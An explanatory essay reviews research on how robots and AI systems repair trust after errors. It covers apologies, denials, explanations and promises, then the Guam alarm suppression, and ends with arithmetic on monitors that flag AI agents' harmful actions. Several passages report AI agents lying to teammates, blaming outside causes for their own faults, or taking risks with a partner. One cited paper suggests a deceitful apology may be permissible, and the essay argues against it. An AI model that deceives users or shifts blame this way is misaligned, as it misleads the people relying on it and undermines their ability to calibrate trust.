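The robot in the virtual office made one mistake and displayed one message about it, but a robot in a real workplace will probably err and apologise more than once. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan used a simulated warehouse robot that picked the wrong box three times to study whether words still help repair trust after several errors.

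### Three wrong boxes

In *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023), a participant and a robot had to move ten boxes onto a conveyor belt. The robot picked a box and presented it, and the participant checked its serial number against a display. The pair gained a point for each correct box they processed and lost one for each incorrect box. A wrong pick also lost them time, which participants could see on the screen.

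In one of these experiments, a robot followed its errors with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. The experiment had 240 participants (Wadley, *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*). *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) found that none of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Denials did worst throughout, while the other three worked about equally well, restoring ratings of the robot's benevolence but not of its ability or integrity.

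Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness only once, at the end, so most of the loss of trust might have followed the first error. The experiment therefore cannot show that the third error was decisive, although Robert told the press that the result supports the adage "three strikes and you're out".

Esterwood and Robert (2022) measured trust after each error in a companion experiment with the same kind of robot, *Having the Right Attitude*. Esterwood reports that the messages made a significant difference only after the second error. The messages don't seem to have gradually lost their effect. It would be strange for a message to help after the second error but not the first or third, and the pattern may be due to chance. The effect of promises also depended on how positive people's attitudes to robots were.

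It would have been worrying if the messages had fully restored ratings of the robot's ability, because an apology doesn't change the robot's record. By the rule of thumb from the first section, a robot that picks seven boxes correctly and three wrongly has an estimated reliability of 8/12, or 67%, while one that picks all ten correctly has 11/12, or 92%. A participant who rated the two as equally able would have been overestimating the one that erred.

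The damage to the robot's perceived integrity is harder to justify, because picking the wrong box is a competence violation. But when a robot apologises or promises to improve and then makes the same mistake two more times, people have some reason to doubt what it says as well as its ability to pick the right box.

### Forgiving, informing, misinforming and forgetting

Esterwood and Robert link each strategy to a different way of changing someone's mind. An apology should encourage forgiveness, an explanation should inform, and a promise should draw attention away from the past so that people forget it. A denial works by misinforming, since it usually shifts blame away from a machine that was at fault.

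Esterwood and Robert, in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human–robot interaction), collected 22 studies of robots. The table counts those that reported whether a strategy repaired trust. It leaves out studies that found only that the effect depended on something else, such as timing.

| Strategy | Typical message | Repaired trust | Did not repair trust | Damaged trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
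| Apology | I'm sorry I did that | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Explanation | I missed the object because my sensors were not calibrated | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Denial | That wasn't my mistake; something else went wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Promise | I'll get it right next time | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A denial can work only if people have some doubt about what happened. Participants in the warehouse had little, because they could see that the serial numbers didn't match. The review suggests that doubt may also explain why the two studies of denial in the table disagree. Denial worked in the study that described the error in an audio recording and failed in the one that showed it on video.

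When the fault is obvious, denying it can be worse for trust than saying nothing. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which this happened under some conditions. However, *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) reports that denial helped repair trust in a game with a robot, as did promises and justifications of the mistake.

In one of the reviewed studies, explanations helped less when the error was more severe. This makes sense if explanations mainly make an error seem understandable, since an understandable error can still be too harmful to risk again.

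A promise to improve can backfire because the next error shows it to be false. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023) ran an online study of a robot whose words repeatedly failed to match its other signals. When the robot promised to improve and then failed again, people trusted it significantly less than when it had given a general apology.

This reaction could be reasonable. Suppose a warehouse worker thinks a robot has a 30% chance of picking the wrong box, and the robot's promise that it has corrected the fault might lower that estimate to 5%. Another wrong box would then surprise the worker more than it would have without the promise, and it would also be evidence that the robot's promises are unreliable. A plain apology contains no prediction, so a second error contradicts it less directly.

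Promises can still work well until the robot breaks them. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites an experiment by Karli and others in which a promise raised trust more than an explanation of the failure did. An experiment that ends before the robot can fail again will therefore tend to make promises look more effective than they would be over months of use.

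A robot's appearance can also change how people take its words. In another of Esterwood's warehouse experiments, people rated a human-like robot as having less integrity than a machine-like one when it apologised, denied fault or made promises. They also rated it as less benevolent when it made promises. People may hold human-like robots to a higher standard of sincerity, which could explain both results.

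### A real effect that is too small to use

What a robot says after an error can restore some trust, even if it doesn't restore all of it. To measure how much it helps, researchers need to compare a robot that says something after an error with one that says nothing. Esterwood and Robert later pooled 22 studies that made this comparison, with 3,763 participants in total.

*Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that repair strategies had a statistically significant but small overall effect, and that apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood considers the effect too small to be "practically meaningful" and thinks researchers need a different approach.

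The positive result for explanations seems to conflict with the earlier review, in which five of six studies found that explanations did not repair trust. Both results could be right, because a study can easily miss a small effect, and a tally of successes and failures would include that miss as evidence of no effect.

The pooled studies averaged 171 participants, or about 43 per group in an experiment with four versions. If explanations raised trust by a fifth of a standard deviation, conventionally called a small effect, a comparison of two such groups would detect it only about 15% of the time, or in roughly one study in six.

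If we also assume that ratings on a 100-point trust scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of that size would be 4 points. A manager deciding whether to install apologising robots would hardly notice it, especially if a single failure lowers trust by 20 points.

### A robot dog with a sad face

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with failures of about that size. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks that resembled construction work. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in storage in the other. In each task, it first succeeded and displayed a glad face, then failed and displayed a sad face while apologising and asking for a second chance.

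The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 100. Before working with the robot, participants had rated it 65.3.

| Moment | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success and glad face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After sad face and apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause for reflection | 65.2 | 61.0 |
| Share of the loss recovered after the apology | 44% | 38% |

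The lower percentage is better read as a difference between the tasks than as a sign that an apology works less well the second time. Naderi and colleagues randomised the task order, so some participants saw the counting failure first. Even the difference between tasks is small for a sample of 30 people.

The experiment also had no robot that failed and stayed silent, so it can't show how much of the recovery came from the apology. Some trust might have returned anyway. In the driving simulator, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve, without any apology.

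The robot's apology improved people's working relationship with it more than their opinion of its work. In the fetching task, ratings of its warmth and communication returned from the mid-60s to the high 70s. Ratings of its competence fell from the 70s after the success to the low 50s after the failure, and recovered only to the low 60s. The questionnaire covered friendliness and pleasantness as well as reliability, so an apology could raise the total score without convincing anyone that the next delivery would be right.

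Participants also had to say whether they would give the robot another chance. After one failure 90% said yes, and after two 63% did. The robot apologised after each failure. Those who refused after the second commonly raised the sensible objection that two errors in two simple tasks meant the robot wasn't reliable enough, which an apology doesn't address.

Apologies did little for people with strong opinions about robots. Among the five most optimistic participants, trust did not rise after the apology in either task. Among the five most pessimistic, trust fell further after the apology in the fetching task. In the counting task it recovered, but only to about its starting level. Groups of five are too small to support firm conclusions, but several of the pessimists explained that on a noisy site with little time, they would rather see the robot act than hear it apologise.

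### Repeated failures and robots that correct themselves

Tabatabaei and colleagues tested more active responses. They had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot arm, with the person and the robot each placing some of the pieces. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where another shape belonged, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding it.

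Some participants saw the same type of failure three times, while others saw each of three types once. Trust and perceived intelligence fell less when the type stayed the same. The difference in perceived intelligence was clearest at the second failure. A person who has seen the gripper slip knows what to watch for, whereas someone who sees a freeze, a wrong piece and a slip may reasonably suspect that the whole robot is unreliable. Muir and Moray's plant operators likewise coped better with a constant fault than with an unpredictable one.

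The robot's response to its failures also varied. Sometimes it carried on without comment, and sometimes it apologised vaguely and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing. At other times it said exactly what had gone wrong, apologised and, if it had misplaced or dropped a piece, corrected the problem. People rated the robot higher when it acknowledged the failure in either way than when it carried on without comment, particularly after failures to place or grasp a piece.

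The vague response did well even though it contained no explanation and left the work to the human. But both responses included an apology, and the informed one often included a repair, so the experiment can't separate the value of noticing a failure from that of apologising for it or fixing it.

Other studies suggest that fixing the mistake helps. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Lane and others in which robots that corrected their own errors without asking permission restored trust better than robots that waited for approval or did nothing. They also cite an online study by Lee and others in which people trusted a robot more when it attempted a repair, even an imperfect one, than when it did nothing.

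Compensation may help too. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) describes an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly violated people's trust during a shared task and responded with a message each time. Compensation did more than the other strategies to restore trust and willingness to work with the robot again, and it reduced discomfort. Unlike an apology, it gives people back some of what they lost because of the error, but it doesn't make another error less likely.

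### AI advisers that blame their data

An AI adviser usually performs no physical actions, so it depends more on words. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consultancy's summary of a research paper, describes two experiments that compared apologies from AI systems and human experts. Participants estimated people's weight or attractiveness with advice from one or the other. The adviser gave accurate estimates at first, then made an obvious error and offered no apology, a bare apology, or an apology that gave a reason.

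People forgave the AI less than the human expert. After an error and an apology, the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the way people move towards an adviser's estimate, fell by 0.45 on average for the AI and by 0.34 for the expert. This supports Prahl and Van Swol's finding that people penalise automated advisers more than human ones. The fall for the AI was also greater for estimates of weight, which have a right answer, than for estimates of attractiveness.

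An apology from the AI without a reason did not significantly restore reliance on its advice or confidence in it. Adding a reason helped restore reliance in the weight task. Blaming outside causes worked better than admitting the AI's own limitations, and it worked better for the AI than for the human expert.

The two reasons were more alike than their labels suggest, since both describe something the AI can't handle. In the version that admitted a limitation, the tool did not yet support certain features of the image. In the version that blamed outside causes, the information fed into the AI had not included similar images. The second may have worked better because it made the failure sound confined to unusual pictures, so people could still trust the AI with ordinary ones. The researchers' own explanation is that people assume an AI's competence is fixed, so admitting a limitation suggests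 that the same error will recur.

*Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study of 37 people, found by contrast that AI agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely seemed more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. The sample is small, and blaming others differs from blaming missing data. The two papers also measured different outcomes, and people can like an agent for taking responsibility but still give its next estimate less weight.

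A chatbot that guides someone through physical work may gain trust by admitting its mistakes. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) had people build LEGO cars with instructions from an assistant that ran on a language model. Trust was significantly higher when the assistant communicated its mistakes than when it made no attempt at repair. Admitting an error is also useful in this setting because the builder may need to know which step to undo.

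Early repair also tended to work better in the LEGO experiment, whereas the evacuation robot's messages worked best at the next decision. The two results may be consistent if repair works best when the person has to act soon. A builder with a misplaced brick has to decide what to do immediately, while a person sitting in a meeting room does not.

### Apologies compared with technical explanations

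A chatbot can respond to an error in ways that a person can't. TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* describes an experiment by Björn Konopka and Manuel Wiesche with 261 participants. After a simulated failure, a chatbot used one of four repairs. Two were human-like (an apology and a question about where it had gone wrong) and two were technical. A "local explanation" used numbers to show how strongly particular words had counted towards the chatbot's interpretation. "Counterfactual options" gave the user alternatives to choose from.

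The human-like and technical repairs restored people's stated trust about equally, but significantly more people continued to use the chatbot after a technical explanation. Similarly, in the apology experiments with AI advisers, giving a reason changed how much people used the advice without significantly changing their confidence in it, so user surveys alone would have missed both effects.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Can “AI” Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025), found that an apology, a local explanation and counterfactual options all raised trust compared with no repair, but asking the user questions did not. Repairs that the chatbot made by itself worked better than those that needed the user's help. A question such as "where did I go wrong?" gives the user extra work just after the chatbot has failed them, and shows that the chatbot still doesn't know what the mistake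 was.

People seem to want apologies to include an explanation. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots and generally preferred the explanatory ones. This preference is only weak evidence about trust, since participants could have liked an explanation for its politeness without then relying more on the chatbot.

### Restoring trust without restoring reliability

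In all these experiments, higher trust counts as a success. But an apology doesn't change how likely the machine is to fail, so a person who trusts it more after hearing one may be making a mistake. Very effective trust repair will lead people to rely too much on a bad machine.

Whether a repair message makes trust more accurate depends on how much the person trusted the robot beforehand. Suppose a robot is right 70% of the time, and a message raises people's estimates of its reliability by 15 percentage points. Someone who had overreacted to an error and estimated 50% would move to 65%, which is closer to the truth. Someone who had correctly estimated 70% would move to 85%, which is too high. The robot doesn't have the information to tell which of these people it is addressing.

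A scripted apology can't improve people's judgement of a robot except by luck, because it doesn't depend on the facts. If a manufacturer programs every robot to apologise after every error, a robot with a loose cable will give the same apology as one that will never fail again, so the apology can't help people tell which one they have.

Defenders of trust repair can argue that a truthful explanation depends on the facts. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues note that earlier research suggests explanations might help people detect a system's inaccurate outputs. If so, an explanation could restore trust when the machine is reliable and lower it when it is not.

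A truthful explanation can help users find errors that a false one would leave uncorrected, even if both restore the same amount of trust. Suppose an AI system that reads images is right on 95% of ordinary images and 40% of unusual ones, and one image in ten is unusual. Overall, it gets 10.5% wrong. Its user has time to check one image in ten and corrects any error they find. If the system truthfully explains that it fails on unusual images, the user can check those, leaving only 4.5% of all images wrong. If it falsely blames a slow connection, the user might check the tenth of images that loaded slowly, leaving about 9.5% wrong.

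The evidence that real explanations help people calibrate their trust is weaker than the argument that they should. An explanation made the students in Dzindolet's study rely more even on an aid that did not warrant it, so they apparently took the explanation as an excuse for the aid's errors. An explanation probably improves calibration only if it tells people when the machine is likely to fail and they can act on that information.

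People also need a way to check the explanation, since it comes from the machine whose reliability is in question. The students who argued with GPT-4.5 could not tell an adviser that made mistakes from one instructed to mislead them. Naderi and colleagues recommend that a brick-counting robot show a photograph, a confidence score and a time stamp so that a worker can verify the count. This would help the worker whether or not it raised trust. Unlike an ordinary apology, which does not aim to lower trust, the photograph should lower it if the count is wrong.

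According to OwnYourAI, the researchers who studied AI apologies accept that a "deceitful" apology, which blames outside causes for an internal fault, might sometimes be permissible if it puts kindness before strict honesty. Their example is a navigation aid that keeps its users calm in a high-stakes situation.

Navigation is a poor example of a case where a device should blame an outside cause to keep its user calm. The crew of the Royal Majesty ran aground because they relied on a faulty navigation system, and being calm did not help them. A driver who believes that an outside cause explains a wrong turn will keep following the device, and if the fault is in the device, the next turn may be wrong too. Panic may sometimes be the greater danger, but a device can tell a driver to slow down and stay in lane without lying about the error.

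The researchers also worry that an apologising AI could draw blame that belongs to its developers, and they question whether a machine without moral agency can apologise sincerely. A message from the company would avoid much of these problems. The company could explain what failed, whether it is fixed and how users can check, and people could hold the company to its promise.

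## Military robot partners that erred or chose to take a risk

The robots and chatbots that apologised had mostly made mistakes. A more autonomous machine can also deliberately put its partner at risk, for instance by taking a dangerous route to save time. Esther Kox of TNO, a Dutch research institute, and colleagues ran two experiments with simulated military missions. Together, the experiments help show whether people respond differently to a mistake than to a deliberate risk.

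### An enemy the robot missed

Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021), in *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, had 66 people, mostly students, play a game resembling a first-person shooter. They had to get back to base with little ammunition, and at three points a virtual robot told them whether it had detected enemies. Its first advice, to take shelter, was right. Next it reported no enemies and advised them to move on, but they encountered an enemy. He shouted, and the edges of the screen turned red until they shot him.

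The robot then admitted that its advice had been wrong. Some participants heard only this admission. Others also heard the robot say that it was sorry, explain that it had reached the wrong conclusion because the enemy was carrying an ally's weapon, or do both.

On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 5.06 after the good advice, 4.01 after the encounter and 4.44 after the message. People regained about 41% of the trust they had lost, about the same share as after the robot dog's apologies.

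Kox and colleagues conclude that expressing regret was crucial, but their result is weak evidence for this. Trust rose clearly only in the group that heard both regret and an explanation, and the rise after regret alone was borderline. Before the robot said anything, the group that heard both had already lost more trust than the groups that heard only one. The groups had identical experiences up to that point, so the difference was presumably due to chance. A group with unusually low ratings at one moment will tend to rise at the next, whatever it hears. Even after its steep rise, this group ended with less trust than the people who heard neither.

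The messages also had no detectable effect on what people intended to do. Participants rated how likely they were to follow each piece of advice, and their average rating for advice to take shelter was about a quarter lower after the encounter than before it, whether or not the robot expressed regret or gave an explanation. The robot's failure to detect an enemy was a poor reason to ignore its next warning, though it was a good reason to doubt its next all-clear.

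### A weak sensor or a faster route

Missing an enemy is a competence violation. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of failure with a deliberate risk in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*. In their experiment, 44 students each went on two missions through areas with hidden explosives, following a virtual partner that could detect them. Early in each mission, the partner steered the student around an explosive, but later there was an explosion a few metres ahead. It was harmless, and the researchers meant it to startle the student.

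In one mission, the partner said it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5 for the three grounds for trust.

| Ground for trust | Explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
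|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the partner explained an error, all three ratings rose, and benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels. After it explained a choice to take a risk, only ability rose. Integrity stayed at about its level after the explosion, and benevolence fell further. Kox and colleagues describe ability as repaired in both cases, but even after the error explanation it regained only 0.6 of the 1.6 points it had lost.

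The researchers had expected an admission of error to do less to restore trust in the partner's ability, since it confirms that the partner couldn't do the job. Some students seem to have blamed the sensor rather than the partner. One wrote of the human partner that "he trusted his device". AI advisers that blamed their data may have benefited from a similar distinction.

The two explanations differed in whether they accepted blame, as well as in the cause they gave. The error explanation included the words "I failed to advise you correctly", which is close to an apology, while the partner that had made a choice admitted no fault. Some of the gap may therefore reflect this difference in blame. There was also no comparison with a partner that gave no explanation, so part of the recovery might have happened anyway, but that can't explain why benevolence rose after one explanation and fell after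 the other.

The choice was a mild breach of trust. The partner didn't lie or break an explicit promise, and the students had themselves been ordered to search quickly as well as thoroughly. The choice was closer to a lapse of benevolence than of integrity, because the partner put the mission ahead of the person following it. The students learned of this priority only after the explosion, and Kox and colleagues think announcing it beforehand would have changed the students' reaction.

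The partner with worse ratings may not have been the more dangerous one to follow. A weak sensor stays weak and can miss an explosive anywhere. The students who forgave the error were given no reason to think the next explosive would be easier to detect. A partner that takes risks to save time is dangerous mainly when the team is late, and someone who knows this can insist on the safer route.

The experiment also did not show whether the ratings would have changed anyone's behaviour. Students had to stay close to the partner throughout, and their willingness to take it on another mission did not differ reliably between the two explanations. Each mission lasted about 12 minutes, and a hidden experimenter steered the partner. Soldiers may have learned to put the mission first, so they might mind the partner's choice to take a risk less than students did.

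### The same failure from a human soldier

Half the students had a four-legged robot as their partner. The rest had a human soldier, and met the person controlling that character beforehand. After the explosion, ratings of ability fell by 1.85 points for the robot and 1.65 for the human, averaged over the two missions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations also worked the same way for both.

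This result counts against the claim that people lose more trust in a machine than in a human after the same failure. So does the pasteurisation experiment, in which operators lost trust just as quickly in a supposed human as in an automatic controller. But the military experiment had only 22 people per group, so it could have missed a modestly larger loss of trust in the robot. Its human and robot were also both animated characters who gave instructions and couldn't hear a reply, so they may have seemed more alike than a real soldier and a real robot would.

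Kox and colleagues cite earlier work in which people judged a robot more harshly than a human for a failure of ability, but judged a human more harshly for a failure of integrity or benevolence. Prahl and Van Swol found a special penalty for automated advisers, but they studied bad advice, which is usually a failure of ability. The penalty might therefore disappear, or even reverse, for failures of integrity or benevolence. This pattern did not appear in the 2025 experiment, which tested for it.

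### Robots that refuse, agents that lie

A robot can also put something else ahead of its partner for a reason the partner would accept. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people fought fires alongside a robot in a computer game of about 20 minutes. Halfway through, the player called the robot to a fire that needed both of them. The robot didn't come for 30 seconds because it was helping someone out of the building, which the player couldn't see. Half the players got the message "I'm busy", while the others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game.

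| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |

Giving players a reason did little to soften the initial drop in trust but seems to have helped trust return. A longer questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, gives less support for this benefit. Scores fell by 6.4 points among players who got no reason and by 5.8 among those who did. Webb and colleagues stress that only the decline in the group without a reason was statistically significant, but the two declines are almost the same size.

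The firefighting robot and the military partner both explained a deliberate choice, but the firefighting robot's explanation appears to have worked much better. One likely reason is that it prioritized rescuing a bystander, which most people will accept more readily than the military partner's choice to save time by putting its teammate at risk. The firefighting robot also gave its reason while it was refusing, and the player came to no harm.

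Even so, trust fell by more than three points when the robot was doing the right thing. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), a paper on machines that depart from instructions for good reasons, argues that an agent may lose trust by acting against people's intuitions even when the outcome is good.

In an online experiment with 156 people, Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (*I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, 2024) found that explanations raised trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed orders but lowered trust in one that had lied. This makes sense because an agent with a good reason can show that it disobeyed to help the team, while explaining a lie confirms that it meant to mislead.

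The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that lay users seemed open to an agent deceiving them when the deception was guaranteed to benefit the team. Outside an experiment, nobody can guarantee that benefit, because the agent's information may be wrong. The book suggests that if the lie turns out badly, people could be much more critical of the agent than if it had made an honest mistake.

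Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023) studied repeated misconduct in teams of two people and an AI teammate, which a researcher played. The AI took either an ethical or an unethical action in each of three missions. Unethical actions affected nearly every measure of trust in the AI but mostly did not affect trust in the other human. Schelble and colleagues also report that trust in the AI was back at its Mission 1 level by Mission 3. However, participants gave their Mission 1 ratings after the AI had acted once, so the comparison doesn't show that trust returned to its level before any misconduct.

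### How much one failure reveals

There is a good argument for changing one's mind more after a breach of integrity than after a mistake. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) makes this argument about trust between people, drawing on earlier social psychology. A skilled person sometimes performs badly, perhaps for lack of motivation, but an unskilled person can't perform far above their level, so one success is stronger evidence about ability than one failure. A dishonest person will often behave honestly, especially under surveillance, but people believe that an honest person would not steal at all, so they learn more about someone's honesty from one theft than from one honest act.

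*Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions* (Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov, 2013) attributes both halves of this pattern to people giving more weight to behaviour they think is rare. Great skill and serious wrongdoing are both uncommon, so people treat each as strong evidence about whoever displays it.

Likelihood ratios show how large the difference can be. A likelihood ratio is the probability of an event under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by that ratio. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a robot is capable and 90% sure that it is honest, or odds of 9 to 1 in each case. Suppose also that a capable robot solves a certain hard problem 60% of the time and an incapable one 5%. When breaking a rule would bring an advantage, an honest robot breaks it 1% of the time and a dishonest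 one 30%.

| What the robot does | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the hard problem | 60/5 = 12 in favour of capable | 99% sure it is capable |
| Fails to solve it | 95/40 = 2.4 in favour of incapable | 79% sure it is capable |
| Keeps the rule | 99/70 = 1.4 in favour of honest | 93% sure it is honest |
| Breaks the rule | 30/1 = 30 in favour of dishonest | 23% sure it is honest |

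A single later success more than makes up for the failure, but the robot has to keep the rule ten times to make up for breaking it once.

These results depend on how rare each event is, not on whether it concerns morals. If a task is so easy that a capable robot fails 1% of the time and an incapable one 30%, a failure is exactly as strong evidence against the robot as the broken rule. This may be why experiments with automation find that a failure changes trust more than a success does, although the argument about human ability predicts the opposite. People mostly give machines routine work, at which a good machine should rarely fail. They also can't excuse a machine's failure by assuming it wasn't trying.

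### Confessing to ignorance and confessing to fraud

Kim and colleagues tested their argument with a filmed job interview. The applicant, a tax accountant, was accused of understating a client's income in her last job, either on purpose or because she didn't know the tax code. In a pilot study, 71 students rated her before and after the accusation. In the main experiment, 200 others rated her after she either apologised or denied responsibility. The table compares the two groups' ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

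| Accusation | Rating of her | Before | After the accusation | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the tax code | Competence | 5.6 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Did it on purpose | Integrity | 5.1 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

Both accusations lowered the relevant rating by about three points, so students initially counted evidence of incompetence against her. Ratings of her competence then recovered considerably whether she apologized or denied the accusation, but ratings of her integrity barely recovered if she apologized. Students were more willing to hire her after a denial than after an apology if she was accused of acting intentionally (4.45 against 3.57), but slightly more willing after an apology if she was accused of ignorance.

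These results suggest that lying may help. In a further experiment with 444 students, the applicant replied, and an official ruling then cleared her or found her guilty. When she was found guilty of intentional misreporting, students rated her integrity about equally low whether she had denied it or confessed (2.7 and 2.6). Kim and colleagues warn managers that the penalty for a false denial may be too small to deter one. However, students were less willing to hire her after a false denial than after a confession (averages of 2.8 and 4.1).

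It's unclear whether denial works as well for machines. Kox and colleagues cite some studies of robots in which denials worked better than apologies after integrity violations, and another that found the opposite. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025), a laboratory study, found that a robot's denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, after both kinds of violation. Its results do support distinguishing between the two, since integrity violations did more damage to moral trust and competence violations affected trust in performance. Regardless of how denial affects trust, a company that programs a robot to deny a breach it has committed is adding a second breach.

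A machine that has made a mistake can do better by showing that the fault is gone. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of chatbots that correct themselves, cites research on robots in which evidence of real improvement raised trust above its original level. Good behaviour is less convincing after a breach of integrity, because a dishonest agent would also behave well while being watched.

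### Smaller lapses

The embezzler is an extreme case, and people seem to judge lesser wrongs differently. In the studies reported in *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*, which used moderate traits and acts, participants thought a moral person was more likely to act immorally than an immoral person was to act morally. If people expect occasional lapses from a decent person, they learn little from a small one. The military partner's decision to hurry may be such a lapse. If so, its effect on trust is a poor guide to the effect of a serious deception.

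Bad impressions may also be easier to revise than the theory suggests. In *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (Siegel, Mathys and colleagues, 2018), participants predicted the choices of two strangers who repeatedly decided whether to give someone painful electric shocks for money. One stranger needed much more money per shock than the other. The researchers made the two strangers' choices equally informative, whereas thefts and ordinary honest acts differ in how informative they are.

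Participants felt less certain of their opinion of the crueller stranger and changed it more readily. The pattern held in several samples but did not appear when participants learned about strong and weak basketball players. Siegel and colleagues think this flexibility helps people forgive someone they have misjudged.

In that experiment, however, every kind choice cost the stranger money, so it was evidence of the stranger's character. A robot that follows a rule when it would gain nothing by breaking it gives hardly any evidence of its character.

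## Warnings that operators switched off and machines that staff obstructed

A car that swerves out of its lane or a teammate that lies gives people one memorable reason to distrust it, while warning systems more often lose trust through a long run of false alarms, each nearly harmless. Operators may then ignore the alarms or switch them off, which is called disuse if the system would have helped. Some workers go further and obstruct a machine their employer wants them to use, though it is much less clear that the machine's errors are why.

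### The altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 flew into high ground about three nautical miles from Guam's airport, at night and near heavy rain. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died, according to *Boeing 747-300*, an account of the accident by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

The island's radar centre had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which alerts a controller by sound and on screen when an aircraft is too low or soon will be. In February 1995 the FAA had started using software that suppressed every warning within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The system reached only 55 miles, so it worked only in a ring one mile wide.

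The suppression was meant to reduce nuisance warnings, which are alarms about aircraft in no danger. The radar centre submitted the change and a regional office approved it as a temporary solution. FAA evaluators noticed the suppression in July 1995 but recorded it as information that needed no follow-up. It remained in place under new software in 1996, and the next evaluation, four months before the crash, did not mention it.

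FAA (2022) reproduces the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash. If the system had worked as originally intended, an alarm would have sounded about 64 seconds before the plane hit the ground. The board considered this enough time for the radar controller to alert the airport tower, the tower to warn the crew, and the crew to avoid the accident.

The missing alarm was a contributing factor, not the main cause. The board mainly blamed the captain, who briefed and flew the approach badly, and the two other crew members, who failed to monitor and challenge him effectively. An alarm would not have guaranteed a rescue. The captain did not react properly to callouts from the plane's ground proximity system. A second radar display in the centre showed a silent warning about six seconds before impact, and the controller was not monitoring the flight. But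 the missing alarm would have sounded 64 seconds before impact and been much harder to miss than the silent warning.

The FAA restored the full system 17 days after the crash, with settings adjusted to reduce false alarms, but controllers still got about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, they would have had about 16,000 between the suppression of the warnings and the crash. No single false alarm could have justified turning the system off, but people who expected thousands of them understandably wanted to.

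Once the warnings at Guam were off, the staff also had no way to learn which ones would have been useful, whereas an operator who stops using a pump controller can still see the pump. The warnings were switched off as a temporary measure, but they stayed off for two and a half years.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alerts when the events it detects are rare. Suppose AI agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990. It produces 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts are true.

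In general, if a proportion p of actions is harmful, and the monitor flags a share h of the harmful actions and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of alerts that are true is

hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]

When p is tiny, the second term in the brackets dominates unless f is also tiny. The table shows the effect of changing one thing in the example.

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
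|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| The monitor catches all 10 harmful actions | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| It flags 0.5% of harmless actions | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| It flags 0.1% of harmless actions | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 100 actions are harmful instead of 10 | 90 | 99 | 48% |

Even if the monitor caught every harmful action, the share of its alerts that are true would barely rise. For just half of them to be true, its designers would have to cut false alarms by more than 90%. Any particular alert is probably false, but a reviewer would be wrong to conclude from this that the monitor is bad at its job, because it catches nine out of ten harmful actions.

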